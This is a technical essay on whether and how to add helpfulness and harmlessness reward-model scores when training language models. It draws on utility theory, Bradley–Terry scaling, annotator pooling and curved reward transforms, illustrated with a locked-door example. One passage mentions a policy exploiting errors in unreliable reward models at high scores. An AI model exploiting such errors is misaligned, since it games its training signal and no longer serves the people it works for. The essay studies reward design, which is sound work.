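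The answer is a condition called **additive independence**. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, define it as indifference between any two lotteries that give each attribute the same probabilities, however the attributes combine. They report that a utility function is a sum over attributes exactly when this condition holds. With two attributes, coin flips are enough to show why. Take any levels x1 and y1 of the first attribute and x2 and y2 of the second. A coin flip between (x1, x2) and (y1, y2) gives each attribute the same probabilities as one between (x1, y2) and (y1, x2). Indifference between them means that

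u(x1, x2) = u(x1, y2) + u(y1, x2) − u(y1, y2).

If we hold y1 and y2 fixed, the right side is a function of x1 plus a function of x2.

Their own example is a person who assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. She prefers health to sickness, whatever her wealth. But an even chance of both or neither has an expected utility of 2.5, while an equal chance of each of the four combinations has one of 2. Health and wealth each have a probability of one half in both lotteries, so her utility is not the sum of a term for health and a term for wealth.

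To apply the test to the locked-door prompt, we need two more responses. Response D, which tells the user how to get a locksmith who will check that she lives there, is as helpful as A and as harmless as C. Response E, which recommends a method that fails to open the door and could injure someone, is as unhelpful as C and as harmful as A. The last column shows what happens if the developer multiplies the scores instead of adding them.

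| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: helpful but harmful | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C: useless but harmless | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D: helpful and harmless | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| E: useless and harmful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip between A and C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Coin flip between D and E | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With weights w1 and w2, each coin flip has an expected total of w1 + w2, so a developer who uses a weighted sum must be indifferent between them, whatever weights she picks.

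Sometimes she should be indifferent between the two coin flips. Suppose that only the user benefits from a helpful response and only a stranger suffers from a harmful one. Under either flip, the user has a half chance of help and the stranger has a half chance of harm. If those chances are all they care about, neither prefers one flip to the other, so Pareto indifference applied to people supports the weighted sum.

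The case is different when one person receives both the help and the harm. Getting through the door matters less to her if the instructions also put her in hospital, so she may well prefer the coin flip between D and E, where help never comes with an injury. OpenAI's rule that truly unsafe content scores zero, however helpful it is, leads to the same preference if D scores higher than C. A developer might instead prefer the other coin flip because she thinks a response like E, which is both unhelpful and harmful, would lose her users' trust. A fixed pair of weights requires indifference between the two coin flips on every prompt, which is hard to defend.

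A decision maker who fails the test still has other formulas. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes a weaker condition, **utility independence**, under which her preferences among lotteries over one attribute do not depend on the level of the other. The person who values health and wealth meets this condition. If it holds for both attributes, and we scale all utilities from 0 to 1, overall utility is

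u = k1 u1 + k2 u2 + (1 − k1 − k2) u1 u2,

where k1 is the utility of an option that is best on the first attribute and worst on the second, and k2 is the reverse. The last term disappears, leaving a weighted sum, only if k1 and k2 add up to 1. OpenAI's rule can also take this form, with k1 equal to 0, although it violates utility independence: extra helpfulness has value in a safe response and none in an unsafe one.

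Keeney checks with the decision maker before choosing between these formulas. For a hospital blood bank in Cambridge, Massachusetts, he questioned the nurse who ordered the blood about two attributes, the share of requested blood that was out of stock and the share that went out of date. He confirmed utility independence before fitting a formula to her preferences.

The result of the check can change which response wins. If we divide the scores by 2 to put them on a scale from 0 to 1, B has 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.45 for harmlessness. If k1 and k2 are both 0.5, the formula is an equal-weight sum, and B wins with 0.525, while A and C each get 0.5. If both are 0.6, the developer prefers the coin flip between A and C to the one between D and E, and B gets 0.576, which is less than the 0.6 that A and C each get.

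Passing the coin-flip test would not justify adding the scores themselves. Additive independence guarantees a sum of some function of helpfulness and some function of harmlessness, but these need not be the numbers the reward models produce. For example, a developer who ranked lotteries by the expected value of exp(helpfulness score) + harmlessness score would be indifferent between the two coin flips. She would value A at 7.4, B at 4.2 and C at 3, so she would choose the lock-picking instructions over the compromise.

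## What does a Bradley–Terry score measure?

The difference between two responses' Bradley–Terry scores measures how often annotators from a given pool, comparing the responses in one respect, would choose one over the other. In the locked-door example, response A (the full lock-picking instructions) scores 2 points higher on helpfulness than response C (the refusal). The log-odds that an annotator chooses A over C are therefore 2, which is a probability of 88 percent. This does not show how much better off anyone would be with A, or what risk anyone would take to get it. Harsanyi's theorem is about choices that involve risk, so a developer applying it has to show that the scores describe those choices too.

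### What the comparisons determine

Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt's scores have their own arbitrary zero point. The comparisons therefore cannot show whether a response that scores 2 on the locked-door prompt is better than one that scores 1 on a request for a recipe.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the arbitrary zero of Bradley–Terry scores as a key limitation, because it makes it hard to choose a threshold above which a response counts as good. The paper's remedy is to train on extra labels that mark responses as good, normal or bad. The arbitrary zero does not affect policy training, since adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies the weight of every response by the same factor, which cancels out.

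The unit is also a convention, but a less obvious one. Suppose each response has a fixed value u for an annotator. At each comparison, the annotator's impression of each response is its value plus a random error, and she picks the response with the higher total. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, with a spread of s, the chance that she chooses y over y' is

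P(y over y') = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(y) − u(y')) / s)).

We can estimate only the ratio of the gap in value to s, the scale of the noise in a rater's choices, from those choices. The Bradley–Terry model sets s to 1, so a gap in scores is a gap in value measured in units of that noise.

Suppose Fay and Gus both value A at 2 units more than C. Fay's errors have a spread of 1, so she chooses A 88 percent of the time. Gus is tired and his errors have a spread of 2, so he chooses A only 73 percent of the time. A reward model that learned from Gus would put A 1 point ahead of C, half the gap it would learn from Fay, although both value A over C by the same amount.

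People can differ a great deal in how strongly a given difference between two options affects their choices. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analysed an experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 judgements about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. Each extra step of difference between the bars raised the log-odds of a correct choice by 0.45 for the least reliable participant and by 2.70 for the most reliable, a factor of six. For bars one step apart, these numbers correspond to about 61 and 94 percent correct. The task tests perception, so the factor could be quite different for annotators who compare texts.

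### When choice frequencies give a scale

Psychologists since Gustav Fechner in the nineteenth century have built scales of sensation from how often people notice a difference. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, applied the idea to preferences. They call u a utility function if, for any four options a, b, c and d,

P(a over b) ≥ P(c over d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

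This resembles the scale that Alt built from direct comparisons of improvements, with choice frequencies in place of judgments about size.

Debreu (1958), in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, gave conditions under which such a function exists. As Davidson and Marschak report them, they are:

- no gaps: if people choose b over a at least as often as some frequency q, and c over a at most that often, then they choose some option d over a with frequency exactly q;
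- the quadruple condition: if P(a over b) ≥ P(c over d), then P(a over c) ≥ P(b over d);
- continuity: P(x over z) varies continuously with P(x over y) and P(y over z).

The quadruple condition is necessary because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) rearranges to u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). When all three conditions hold, u is unique except for its unit and zero point, so choice frequencies can produce an interval scale without lotteries.

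Debreu's conditions do not determine which probability goes with which gap. The Bradley–Terry model adds a formula that does, and R. Duncan Luce showed in 1959 what that formula assumes about choice. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) sets out his Choice Axiom. Under this axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on the menu. Equivalently, the chance of choosing an option from a menu equals the chance that the choice falls within a smaller part of the menu containing that option, times the chance of choosing the option when only that part is offered.

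Luce proved that if the axiom holds and every option has some chance of being chosen, the chance of each option is proportional to the exponential of a score. For two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. It implies that odds multiply along a chain. In the locked-door example, the odds are 2.2 to 1 for A over B and 3.3 to 1 for B over C, so they must be 7.4 to 1 for A over C.

This kind of scale depends on noisy choices. If annotators always chose A over B and B over C, their choices would reveal only the order of the three responses. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) makes the same point about a wider class of models, in which the utility function does not matter once all choices between distinct options are deterministic. Training Bradley–Terry scores on such choices could keep reducing the loss by widening the gaps between the scores.

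Davidson and Marschak use money to illustrate the problem. People always choose six cents over five, and they always choose a large sum over nothing. By the definition above, the two gaps in utility would be equal, which is absurd. Davidson and Marschak cite an old rule from psychophysics that differences people notice equally often are equal, "unless noticed always or never". For a reward model, choice frequencies are therefore least informative about the size of a difference when everyone notices it.

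The rule can also fail when people's choices vary. Any utility function of this kind implies **strong stochastic transitivity**, which means that if people choose a over b at least half the time, and b over c more than half the time, they choose a over c with a frequency at least as high as the larger of those two. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes a robust class of cases in which this condition fails and only a weaker one holds.

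The problem can arise when some pairs are easier to compare than others. Suppose annotators compare response B with a copy that contains a spelling mistake, and 95 percent choose the clean version. The log-odds are about 3, which is more than the gap between the full instructions and the refusal. Since annotators choose A over B 69 percent of the time, strong stochastic transitivity requires them to choose A over the misspelt copy at least 95 percent of the time. They would probably choose A only slightly more than 69 percent of the time. *Time will tell* (2018) identifies the assumption that excludes such cases. Logit models, which include Bradley–Terry, assume that the random difference in utility has the same distribution for every pair, apart from a shift in its average.

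The Choice Axiom can hold without the scores measuring how good the options are. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* that choices satisfy the axiom exactly when they look like random tie-breaking, done in a certain consistent way, among options that are all best according to some preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, every response has some chance of being chosen over every other, so on this account they all tie. The annotators would find A, B and C equally helpful but tend to break ties in favour of A. This is a strange description of people who choose A over C 88 percent of the time, but it predicts the same choices as the ordinary description, in which they find A more helpful.

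### Choice frequencies and lotteries

A vNM utility is also on an interval scale, but the evidence for it comes from choices among lotteries. On helpfulness, B's score of 1.2 is 60 percent of the way from C's score to A's. If these scores were someone's vNM utilities, she would be indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of A and a 40 percent chance of C. Standard comparison data contain no such gambles, because the annotator sees two complete responses and picks one. Someone who dreads a refusal might insist on a 90 percent chance of A before giving up B, but she could still choose between any two of the responses with exactly the frequencies that the scores predict.

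Debreu treated the two kinds of evidence in separate papers. *Cardinal Utility for Even-chance Mixtures of Pairs of Sure Prospects*, also from 1958, concerns coin flips between outcomes. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, also treat choice under uncertainty and stochastic choice separately. They describe vNM utility as **relatively cardinal**, meaning that it is unique up to unit and zero point only for a given format, here expected values.

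The same is true of Bradley–Terry scores, with the logistic formula as the format. The exponentials of the helpfulness scores (7.4, 3.3 and 1) are the strengths in Bradley and Terry's original formula, and their ratios predict the same choices as the differences between the scores. Weymark's objection to vNM utility therefore has a counterpart here, because both sets of numbers fit the choice frequencies equally well.

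We need a further premise to connect the two scales, and Davidson and Marschak's report gives one in a footnote. Under this premise, the **even-chance midpoint condition**, someone chooses a over a coin flip between a and b exactly as often as she chooses the coin flip over b. If the condition holds for A and C, the coin flip between them must score 1 for helpfulness, so annotators would choose A over the coin flip 73 percent of the time, and the coin flip over C just as often. Developers could test this by asking annotators to compare A with a model that gives A half the time and C the other half.

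Even if developers collected choices among lotteries, fitting a separate score to each lottery would not guarantee that its score was the expected score of its outcomes. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) defines a model in which the chance of choosing one lottery over another depends on the difference between their utilities, but a lottery's utility is the expected utility of its outcomes only in a special case. Bradley–Terry scores could therefore fit annotators' choices among lotteries perfectly even if the coin flip between A and C scored 0.5 or 1.5.

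### Pooling annotators

A reward model usually learns from many annotators' choices without using information about who made each one. The fitted score gap between two responses can then have the opposite sign from the average of the annotators' own gaps. This can happen, for example, when 30 percent of annotators strongly favour one response and the rest mildly favour the other.

| Annotators | Gap in favour of the first response | Chance of choosing the first response |
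|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | +6 | 99.8% |
| 70 percent | −1 | 26.9% |
| Whole pool | +1.1 on average | 48.8% |

A Bradley–Terry model fits the pooled frequency of 48.8 percent, whose log-odds are about −0.05. The reward model therefore scores the second response slightly higher, although the average gap favours the first by 1.1. The minority already choose the first response almost every time, so a stronger preference would barely change the data. If their gap were 60 instead of 6, the average gap would be 17.3, but the pooled frequency would still be 48.8 percent.

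*The Sign Estimator* shows that standard training recovers a weighted average of the annotators' utilities, up to a change of unit, if each annotator's utility is a weighted sum of features of the response and the differences in features between paired responses follow a normal distribution. Each annotator's weight depends on how variable their choices are, so the annotators with the most predictable choices have the least influence. For someone who chooses one response with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.20 when p is 73 percent and 0.002 when p is 99.8 percent.

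The paper's alternative, the sign estimator, maximises how often the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one, ignoring the size of the gap. If annotators' utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, this recovers the order of the responses by average utility. Without that symmetry, the order can be wrong. In the example above, 51.2 percent of choices favour the second response, so the sign estimator would also rank it first. The paper acknowledges that no method can recover the average in general.

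To test the method, the experimenters selected 200 of more than 2,500 "digital twins", personas each based on one person's answers to about 500 questions. They took 43,834 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data and prompted GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, to obtain the probability that each persona would prefer one response to the other. They converted these probabilities into utilities and treated the average utility as the truth. Then they simulated individual choices and compared the two training methods.

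In this experiment a utility function is a list of 2,880 numbers, so one can measure the angle between an estimate and the true average. The angle was about 63 degrees for standard training and 41 degrees for the sign estimator. The estimate ordered the two responses differently from the true average in 11.6 percent of pairs with standard training and 8.2 percent with the sign estimator. The improvement was larger when the experimenters exaggerated the differences between personas.

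This is good evidence that pooling distorts an average and that the new method reduces the distortion, at least for simulated people. But the experimenters derived the true utilities from choice probabilities, so the experiment cannot show that these utilities measure anything beyond choice frequencies. The paper describes annotators with very predictable choices as caring most strongly or having the most informed opinions, but they might also just be more careful. The most reliable participant in the experiment with rotated bars presumably did not care six times as much about angles as the least reliable one. Averaging Fay's gap of 2 with Gus's gap of 1 treats Fay as caring twice as much, when by assumption they care equally.

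*The Sign Estimator* uses Harsanyi's theorem to justify its target, the average utility, but correctly notes in a footnote that its own notion of utility is "over deterministic outcomes, rather than stochastic prospects". This difference undermines the justification, because the theorem supports adding numbers that describe how users rank lotteries, whereas the paper estimates numbers that describe how often users choose one response over another when they can see both.

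### Attention and habit

Xing questions whether an annotator's choices reflect even their own considered judgment of the responses. He separates the reward an annotator would assign after weighing everything relevant from what the annotator notices in practice. For each pair of responses,

log-odds of the choice = default + attention × difference in considered reward.

Attention is zero or positive, and it is low when the difference is hard to see. The default covers influences such as the order of the responses, their format or a liking for confident prose. The equation is inspired by an economic theory in which people ration their attention because it takes effort, but Xing adopts it as a simplified model without fully deriving it from the theory.

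Xing proves that, for a finite set of responses linked by comparisons, Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the choice frequencies exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle. In the locked-door example, the log-odds are 0.8 for A over B, 1.2 for B over C and −2 for C over A, which add up to zero. If annotators chose A over C only 73 percent of the time, the log-odds for C over A would be about −1, the sum would be about 1, and no three scores would fit all three frequencies. When exact scores exist, they are unique except for an added constant.

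But exact scores need not be considered rewards. If attention is the same for every pair and each response has its own default appeal, the fitted score is

attention × considered reward + default appeal.

Suppose B is 1 point more helpful than A on reflection, attention is 0.5, and annotators' taste for detail gives A an advantage of 0.8. The log-odds of choosing A over B are then 0.8 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.3, so annotators choose A 57 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model can fit this frequency exactly, but it then scores A above B even though B is more helpful.

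Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even without defaults. Xing gives an example with three responses whose considered rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the log-odds are 0.1 for the best over the middle one, 0.1 for the best over the worst and 0.5 for the middle one over the worst. The majority prefers the better response in every pair, but the log-odds do not add up to zero around the cycle. If each pair appears equally often in the data, the closest fit gives the best response a score of about 0.27, the middle one 0.33 and the worst 0. The middle response comes first because annotators see its advantage over the worst one more easily than they see the best response's advantage over either.

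More comparisons of the same kind would not solve this. Xing proves that any considered rewards we propose fit the choice frequencies exactly under some set of defaults. An even split between two responses may mean that they are equally good, or that one has a serious fault that few annotators notice. Extra measurements, such as response times, could help separate these cases. In the experiment with the bars, the average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference.

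Xing also looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. He dropped ties and kept pairs of models with at least 100 votes, which left 32 models and 15,001 votes. Cycles made up 4.2 percent of the variation in the log-odds. If a single score per model had generated the votes, noise would have produced about 2.5 percent on average, and a share as high as 4.2 percent would have been very unlikely (p = 0.008). When he counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence for cycles was weaker (p = 0.06).

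The cycles need not come from limited attention, because the data combine many voters and prompts, which can also produce cycles. The cycles were also small, so a single score per model described these votes well, though not perfectly. But a close fit is compatible with defaults as large as those in the example of A and B.

### What a good fit cannot show

If the individuals in Harsanyi's theorem are annotators or users, nobody has shown from comparison data that their rankings of lotteries over responses meet the vNM conditions, or that a reward model's scores would be their vNM utilities if they did. Pareto indifference then doesn't clearly apply to the scores, because two policies may have the same average scores even if no annotator considers them equally good. A developer can avoid this problem by stipulating that "helpfulness" ranks policies by their average helpfulness score. That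 ranking automatically meets the vNM conditions, but the annotators' choices are no reason to accept the stipulation.

Even a perfect fit to the comparisons would not show how people rank lotteries. Hana and Ivo could both choose between A, B and C with exactly the frequencies that the helpfulness scores predict, while Hana ranks lotteries by expected score and Ivo ranks them by the expected exponential of the score.

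| Option | Hana's value | Ivo's value |
|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 2 | 7.4 |
| B for certain | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| C for certain | 0 | 1 |
| Coin flip between A and C | 1 | 4.2 |

Hana prefers a model that always gives B to one that gives A half the time and C half the time, and Ivo has the opposite preference. Both meet the vNM conditions, and a reward model trained on either one's comparisons would learn the same scores and predict new comparisons equally well. We could tell them apart only by asking about lotteries. Even then, their answers would establish each person's vNM utility, and we would need a separate argument to connect that utility with anyone's welfare.

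## Does anything favour adding the scores over combining them another way?

An advantage of adding Bradley–Terry scores is that a weighted sum ranks responses the same way wherever the scores' arbitrary zero points are set. But many other formulas fit annotators' comparisons equally well, and the comparisons give no evidence that the scores have the curvature of anyone's vNM utility. Developers would have to ask people about lotteries to find out whether they do.

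### Relabelling the scores

Weymark's objection to vNM utility also applies to reward-model scores. A developer could replace every helpfulness score with its exponential, or with the logarithm of its sigmoid, and the more helpful of two responses would still have the higher number. The sigmoid of a score r is 1 / (1 + exp(−r)), which is the chance that annotators would choose the response over one that scores 0.

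The table applies these functions to the scores of the three responses to the locked-door prompt, then adds the results. Response A gives full lock-picking instructions, B gives a general explanation and C is a refusal. The last column assumes that the reference model produces all three equally often and that β, the strength of the drift penalty, is 0.1.

| What the developer adds | A | B | C | How often the trained policy gives B |
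|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 58% |
| Exponentials of scores | 8.39 | 5.78 | 8.39 | Almost never |
| Logarithms of sigmoids | −0.82 | −0.60 | −0.82 | 81% |

B falls from first to last when the developer adds exponentials of the scores, and it wins more clearly when she adds logarithms of their sigmoids. An exponential rises faster and faster, so one very high score outweighs two moderate ones. The logarithm of a sigmoid flattens out as the score rises, so excellence on one objective does little to make up for a poor score on the other.

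The annotators' comparisons provide no basis for choosing between the rows, because inverting the exponential or the logarithm of the sigmoid recovers the original scores.

### An argument from the zero point

The zero point of each score is arbitrary, so a developer could add 5 to every harmlessness score. This would leave the ranking in the first row unchanged, but in the second row it would multiply the harmlessness exponentials by about 148, and C would easily rank first.

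The third row depends on the zero point too. C scores 0 on helpfulness and A scores 0 on harmlessness, so the developer is in effect comparing each response with the worst one on each objective. She could instead choose a single reference response for both objectives. If the two judgments are independent, the chance that a response beats the reference on both is the product of its two sigmoids. Ranking by this product is the same as ranking by the sum of the sigmoids' logarithms.

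| Reference response | A's chance | B's chance | C's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| B | 20% | 25% | 17% |
| C | 10% | 19% | 25% |

Each response wins when it is the reference, although the comparisons behind every row are the same.

This suggests an argument for the plain sum. Suppose a developer ranks responses only by their two scores, and wants the ranking to stay the same wherever the zero points lie. Suppose also that she finds A, with scores (2, 0), exactly as good as C, with scores (0, 2). If she prefers a response with scores (1, 1) to A, subtracting 1 from every helpfulness score and adding 1 to every harmlessness score must preserve that preference. The shift turns (1, 1) into (0, 2) and (2, 0) into (1, 1), so she must also prefer C to (1, 1). She therefore prefers C to A, which contradicts her indifference between them. The opposite preference leads to a similar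 contradiction, so (1, 1) must be exactly as good as A and C.

The same reasoning works for other scores. If higher scores are always better and the ranking has no sudden jumps, equally good responses must lie on parallel straight lines, as they do under a weighted sum.

This is a good argument when nobody has a reason to choose a particular zero point. But a developer who thinks that a polite refusal is harmless enough does have a reason, and her ranking should depend on it.

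The argument also doesn't show how to rank lotteries. The exponential of the sum, exp(r1 + r2), ranks responses exactly as the sum does. Ranking lotteries by its expected value doesn't depend on the zero points either, because moving them multiplies every value by the same factor. But the two formulas can rank risky options differently. Suppose we compare B, which has a total of 2.1, with a coin flip between a response with a total of 4 and one with a total of 0. The expected sum is 2 for the coin flip and 2.1 for B, so B ranks higher. The expected exponential is 27.8 for the coin flip and 8.2 for B, so the coin flip ranks higher.

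The standard rule for combining independent evidence adds log-odds, but it doesn't justify adding the scores, even though gaps between scores are log-odds. The rule applies to evidence about the same question. Suppose we start from even odds that a defendant is guilty. If one witness's evidence alone would make guilt twice as likely as innocence, and another's would make it three times as likely, together they make it six times as likely. Annotators who compare responses for helpfulness answer a different question from those who compare them for harmlessness.

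### Expected reward

A better defence of the sum against Weymark is that developers do more than rank responses. They train a policy, which is a lottery over responses, to maximise the expected value of the combined score R. R therefore serves as a vNM utility, and replacing it with its exponential would change which policies rank highest. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) likewise describes the training objective as "a regularised expected-utility problem over choice probabilities".

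The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor proportional to exp(R/β), so changing the gap between two values of R changes the policy even if their order stays the same.

This shows that curvature matters, but not that the scores have the right curvature, because the formula works for any R. Training can maximise the expected value of exponentials or of logarithms of sigmoids just as easily, which is why the first table has three different policies. If a developer already knew which lotteries over responses were better, she could work out what R should be. But training a policy on expected R does not show that R describes which lotteries are better.

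The drift penalty also prevents the whole objective from being a vNM utility. With plain sums and β at 0.1, a policy that always gives A and one that always gives C both have a value of 1.89. A policy that gives each half the time drifts less from the reference model and has a value of 1.96. Ranking a mixture of two equally good policies above both of them violates the independence condition, so only the expected-reward term can be a vNM utility.

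Lambert writes that the vNM theorem in theory justifies constructing reward functions, but he also gives reasons to doubt its assumptions in this setting. A single number may leave out some of the preferences that matter in a situation, and people's preferences change over time. Even where the assumptions hold, Bradley–Terry scores do not come from choices among lotteries.

### The missing test

B's helpfulness score is 60 percent of the way from C's to A's, so a judge whose vNM utilities match the scores should be indifferent between B and a lottery with a 60 percent chance of A and a 40 percent chance of C. If the judge's vNM utility is some other function of the score, a different chance of A will make the judge indifferent. The equivalent test for harmlessness compares B with a lottery that gives some chance of C and otherwise A.

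| The judge's vNM utility | Helpfulness: chance of A that is as good as B | Harmlessness: chance of C that is as good as B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 60% | 45% | 105% |
| Exponential of score | 36% | 23% | 59% |
| Logarithm of sigmoid | 76% | 62% | 138% |

These chances can determine which response is best. Suppose the developer is indifferent between A and C, and her own utility is the sum of one term per objective. Then B is better than both exactly when the two chances add up to more than 100 percent.

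Developers would need more than one answer from a judge to show that the judge's ranking meets the vNM conditions. For example, suppose a judge is indifferent between B for certain and a 60 percent chance of A, otherwise C. By independence, the judge should also be indifferent between a 50 percent chance of B and a 30 percent chance of A, with C otherwise in both cases. Developers would need to check this too.

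The wording of the question would also matter. If it describes one user who might get any of the responses, the judge has to think about risk. If it describes a thousand users who get different responses, the judge may also consider whether it is fair to help some and refuse others.

### Training on curved scores

Several groups have trained models on curved functions of scores, and some have compared the results with a plain sum. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived the log-sigmoid formula from a definition of the goal. They call a response good if annotators would prefer it to a chosen reference response. They want the policy to multiply each response's probability under the reference model by

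(chance that the response is good)^(1/β).

Training multiplies the probability of a response by exp(R/β), so R must be the logarithm of the chance that the response is good. With several objectives, if the judgments about a given response are independent, the chance that it is good on all of them is a product, and the logarithm of that product is a sum. This clearly justifies adding without using Harsanyi's theorem, but it applies to the logarithms of sigmoids, not to the scores themselves.

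In an example from Wang and colleagues, annotators would choose one response over the reference 99 percent of the time, and another 99.9 percent of the time. With β at 1, training on raw scores multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by about 10. Training with the log-sigmoid formula multiplies it by only 1.01. If the reference is already good, a person might hardly notice the difference between the two responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that Bradley–Terry rewards "don't automatically correspond to utilities".

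Another of their examples involves two objectives. One response beats the reference 90 percent of the time on each, while the other response beats it 45 percent of the time on the first objective and 99 percent on the second. Their raw scores add up to the same total, but the log-sigmoid formula favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The reference score for harmlessness was that of a stock refusal, and the one for helpfulness was a score that about 15 percent of the starting model's responses exceeded. At every strength of the drift penalty, the log-sigmoid formula improved helpfulness and harmlessness together by more than the plain sum did, as measured by a separate evaluator model.

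This is good evidence that the formula produces better policies by that standard, but it could do so for either of two reasons. People may care less about further improvements to a good response. Or the reward models may be unreliable at high scores, as Wang and colleagues also suggest, in which case giving little credit for high scores leaves the policy fewer errors to exploit. The second explanation could be true even if the correct score for each response were exactly someone's vNM utility.

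Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrowed a curve from economics that follows the Inada conditions, under which an extra unit of a good is worth a great deal to someone who has almost none and very little to someone who has plenty. They replaced a score above a threshold with the logarithm of 1 plus the excess, and a score below it with minus the shortfall times a penalty factor. They transformed only the harmlessness score, with a threshold of 0 and a penalty factor of 2, and then added the helpfulness score.

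They trained a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, and a larger Gemma model compared its responses with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Leaving out ties, the new model won 75 percent of the comparisons for harmlessness and 52 percent for helpfulness. When they kept the penalty but removed the logarithm, these figures were 65 and 60 percent, so the curve above the threshold mostly traded helpfulness for harmlessness. When they kept the logarithm but removed the penalty, the model became evasive and won only 7 percent of the helpfulness comparisons.

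Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the penalty, which doubles the weight on harmlessness below the threshold. The plain sum in the comparison had equal weights. A larger weight on harmlessness might have achieved some of the same gain without any curve. The threshold is also a choice of zero point. With the formula, A wins the locked-door example if the threshold is 0, B wins if it is 1, and C wins if it is 2.

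*OneTrans-GSR* (2026), from an e-commerce team at ByteDance, uses a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them. The system chooses which products, videos and adverts to show a shopper. Its reward models learn from clicks and purchases, so they are not Bradley–Terry models of annotators' comparisons. The system takes the exponential of the scores for clicks, orders and sales value, then rescales the results, along with a fourth score that predicts repeat purchases, to run from 0 to 1 within each group of candidate selections.

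Multiplying exponentials is the same as adding the scores inside them, so without the rescaling, the geometric mean of the first three would rank selections exactly as a weighted sum of scores does. Because of the rescaling, a selection that is the worst in its group on one measure gets a low total even if it is excellent on the others.

The team used the reward models' own estimates to compare four training methods. The geometric mean did best on orders and sales value, but a method that standardises rewards before adding them did best on clicks. In an online test, sales per user rose by 2.6 percent, but the new system replaced the whole previous one, so the geometric mean may not have caused the rise.

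### Bradley–Terry values as costs

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, fitted Bradley–Terry values and used their exponentials as amounts of harm. Their benchmark contains 15,000 questions, each with a cost for answering it wrongly. Language models acting as judges looked at four questions at a time and picked the ones where a wrong answer would have the most and the least serious consequences. A Bradley–Terry model turned these choices into a value η for each question, and the cost is

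L = 2 × exp(η − median η).

The costs range from 0.07 to 105, compared with a benefit of 1 for a correct answer. Lei and colleagues chose the exponential because it keeps costs positive and makes the ratio of two costs equal the ratio of the fitted strengths. They set the median cost at 2, citing evidence that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains.

This choice affects when a model should answer. The benchmark's main setting charges 2 for refusing a question that has an answer. A model whose answer is correct with probability p should therefore give it when

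p − (1 − p)L ≥ −2, or p ≥ (L − 2) / (L + 1).

If a question like this has a cost of 105, the model should answer only if it is at least 97 percent likely to be right. If the cost instead rose linearly with η, as 2 + η − median η, the same question would have a cost of about 6, and a 57 percent chance of being right would be enough. However, this formula would give the least serious questions negative costs, which is a reason to avoid it.

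To check the judges, Lei and colleagues asked 25 people to make the same kind of choices about 1,500 of the questions. The correlation between the human and machine rankings was 0.71. This supports the order of the costs but not the exponential, because a rank correlation depends only on order and would also be 0.71 if the costs were linear. Developers who add reward-model scores start from the same kind of statistical model as Lei and colleagues, who use exponentials as costs, and neither group has evidence for its choice of curvature.

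### Asking for amounts

Developers could also ask annotators directly how much better one response is than another, and *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* argues that they should. Its main theorem concerns two models that differ on two prompts, with each model better on one. Two developers could agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would then prefer different models despite making identical comparisons of responses, so no method that learns only from such comparisons can always pick the right model. The proof assumes that a developer's comparisons never vary, so it does not rule out learning the size of a difference from how often annotators disagree, as developers try to do with the Bradley–Terry model.

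The paper argues separately against the Bradley–Terry model. Annotators would almost always prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice. Because annotators would be about equally consistent in both cases, the model treats the two improvements as equally large. Davidson and Marschak illustrated the same problem with sums of money.

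The paper also points out that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, which is not enough to show how often annotators would make the same choice. A reward model can estimate that frequency from many similar pairs, but the estimate then depends on which pairs the network treats as similar.

The experimenters hired five people to label more than 25,000 pairs of responses. For each pair, the labeller entered the most they would be happy to pay to get the better response, though no money changed hands. For some labels, they instead valued each improvement relative to a standard one. The experimenters divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation to make them comparable. The labellers reported that valuing improvements took 6 to 10 percent longer than making simple comparisons. One labeller assigned 6.34 to getting a full answer about data structures instead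 of a spreadsheet error code, while a choice between two accurate explanations of "nuclear family" received only 0.13.

The experimenters then used Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They compared the standard version with one that learns from the amounts.

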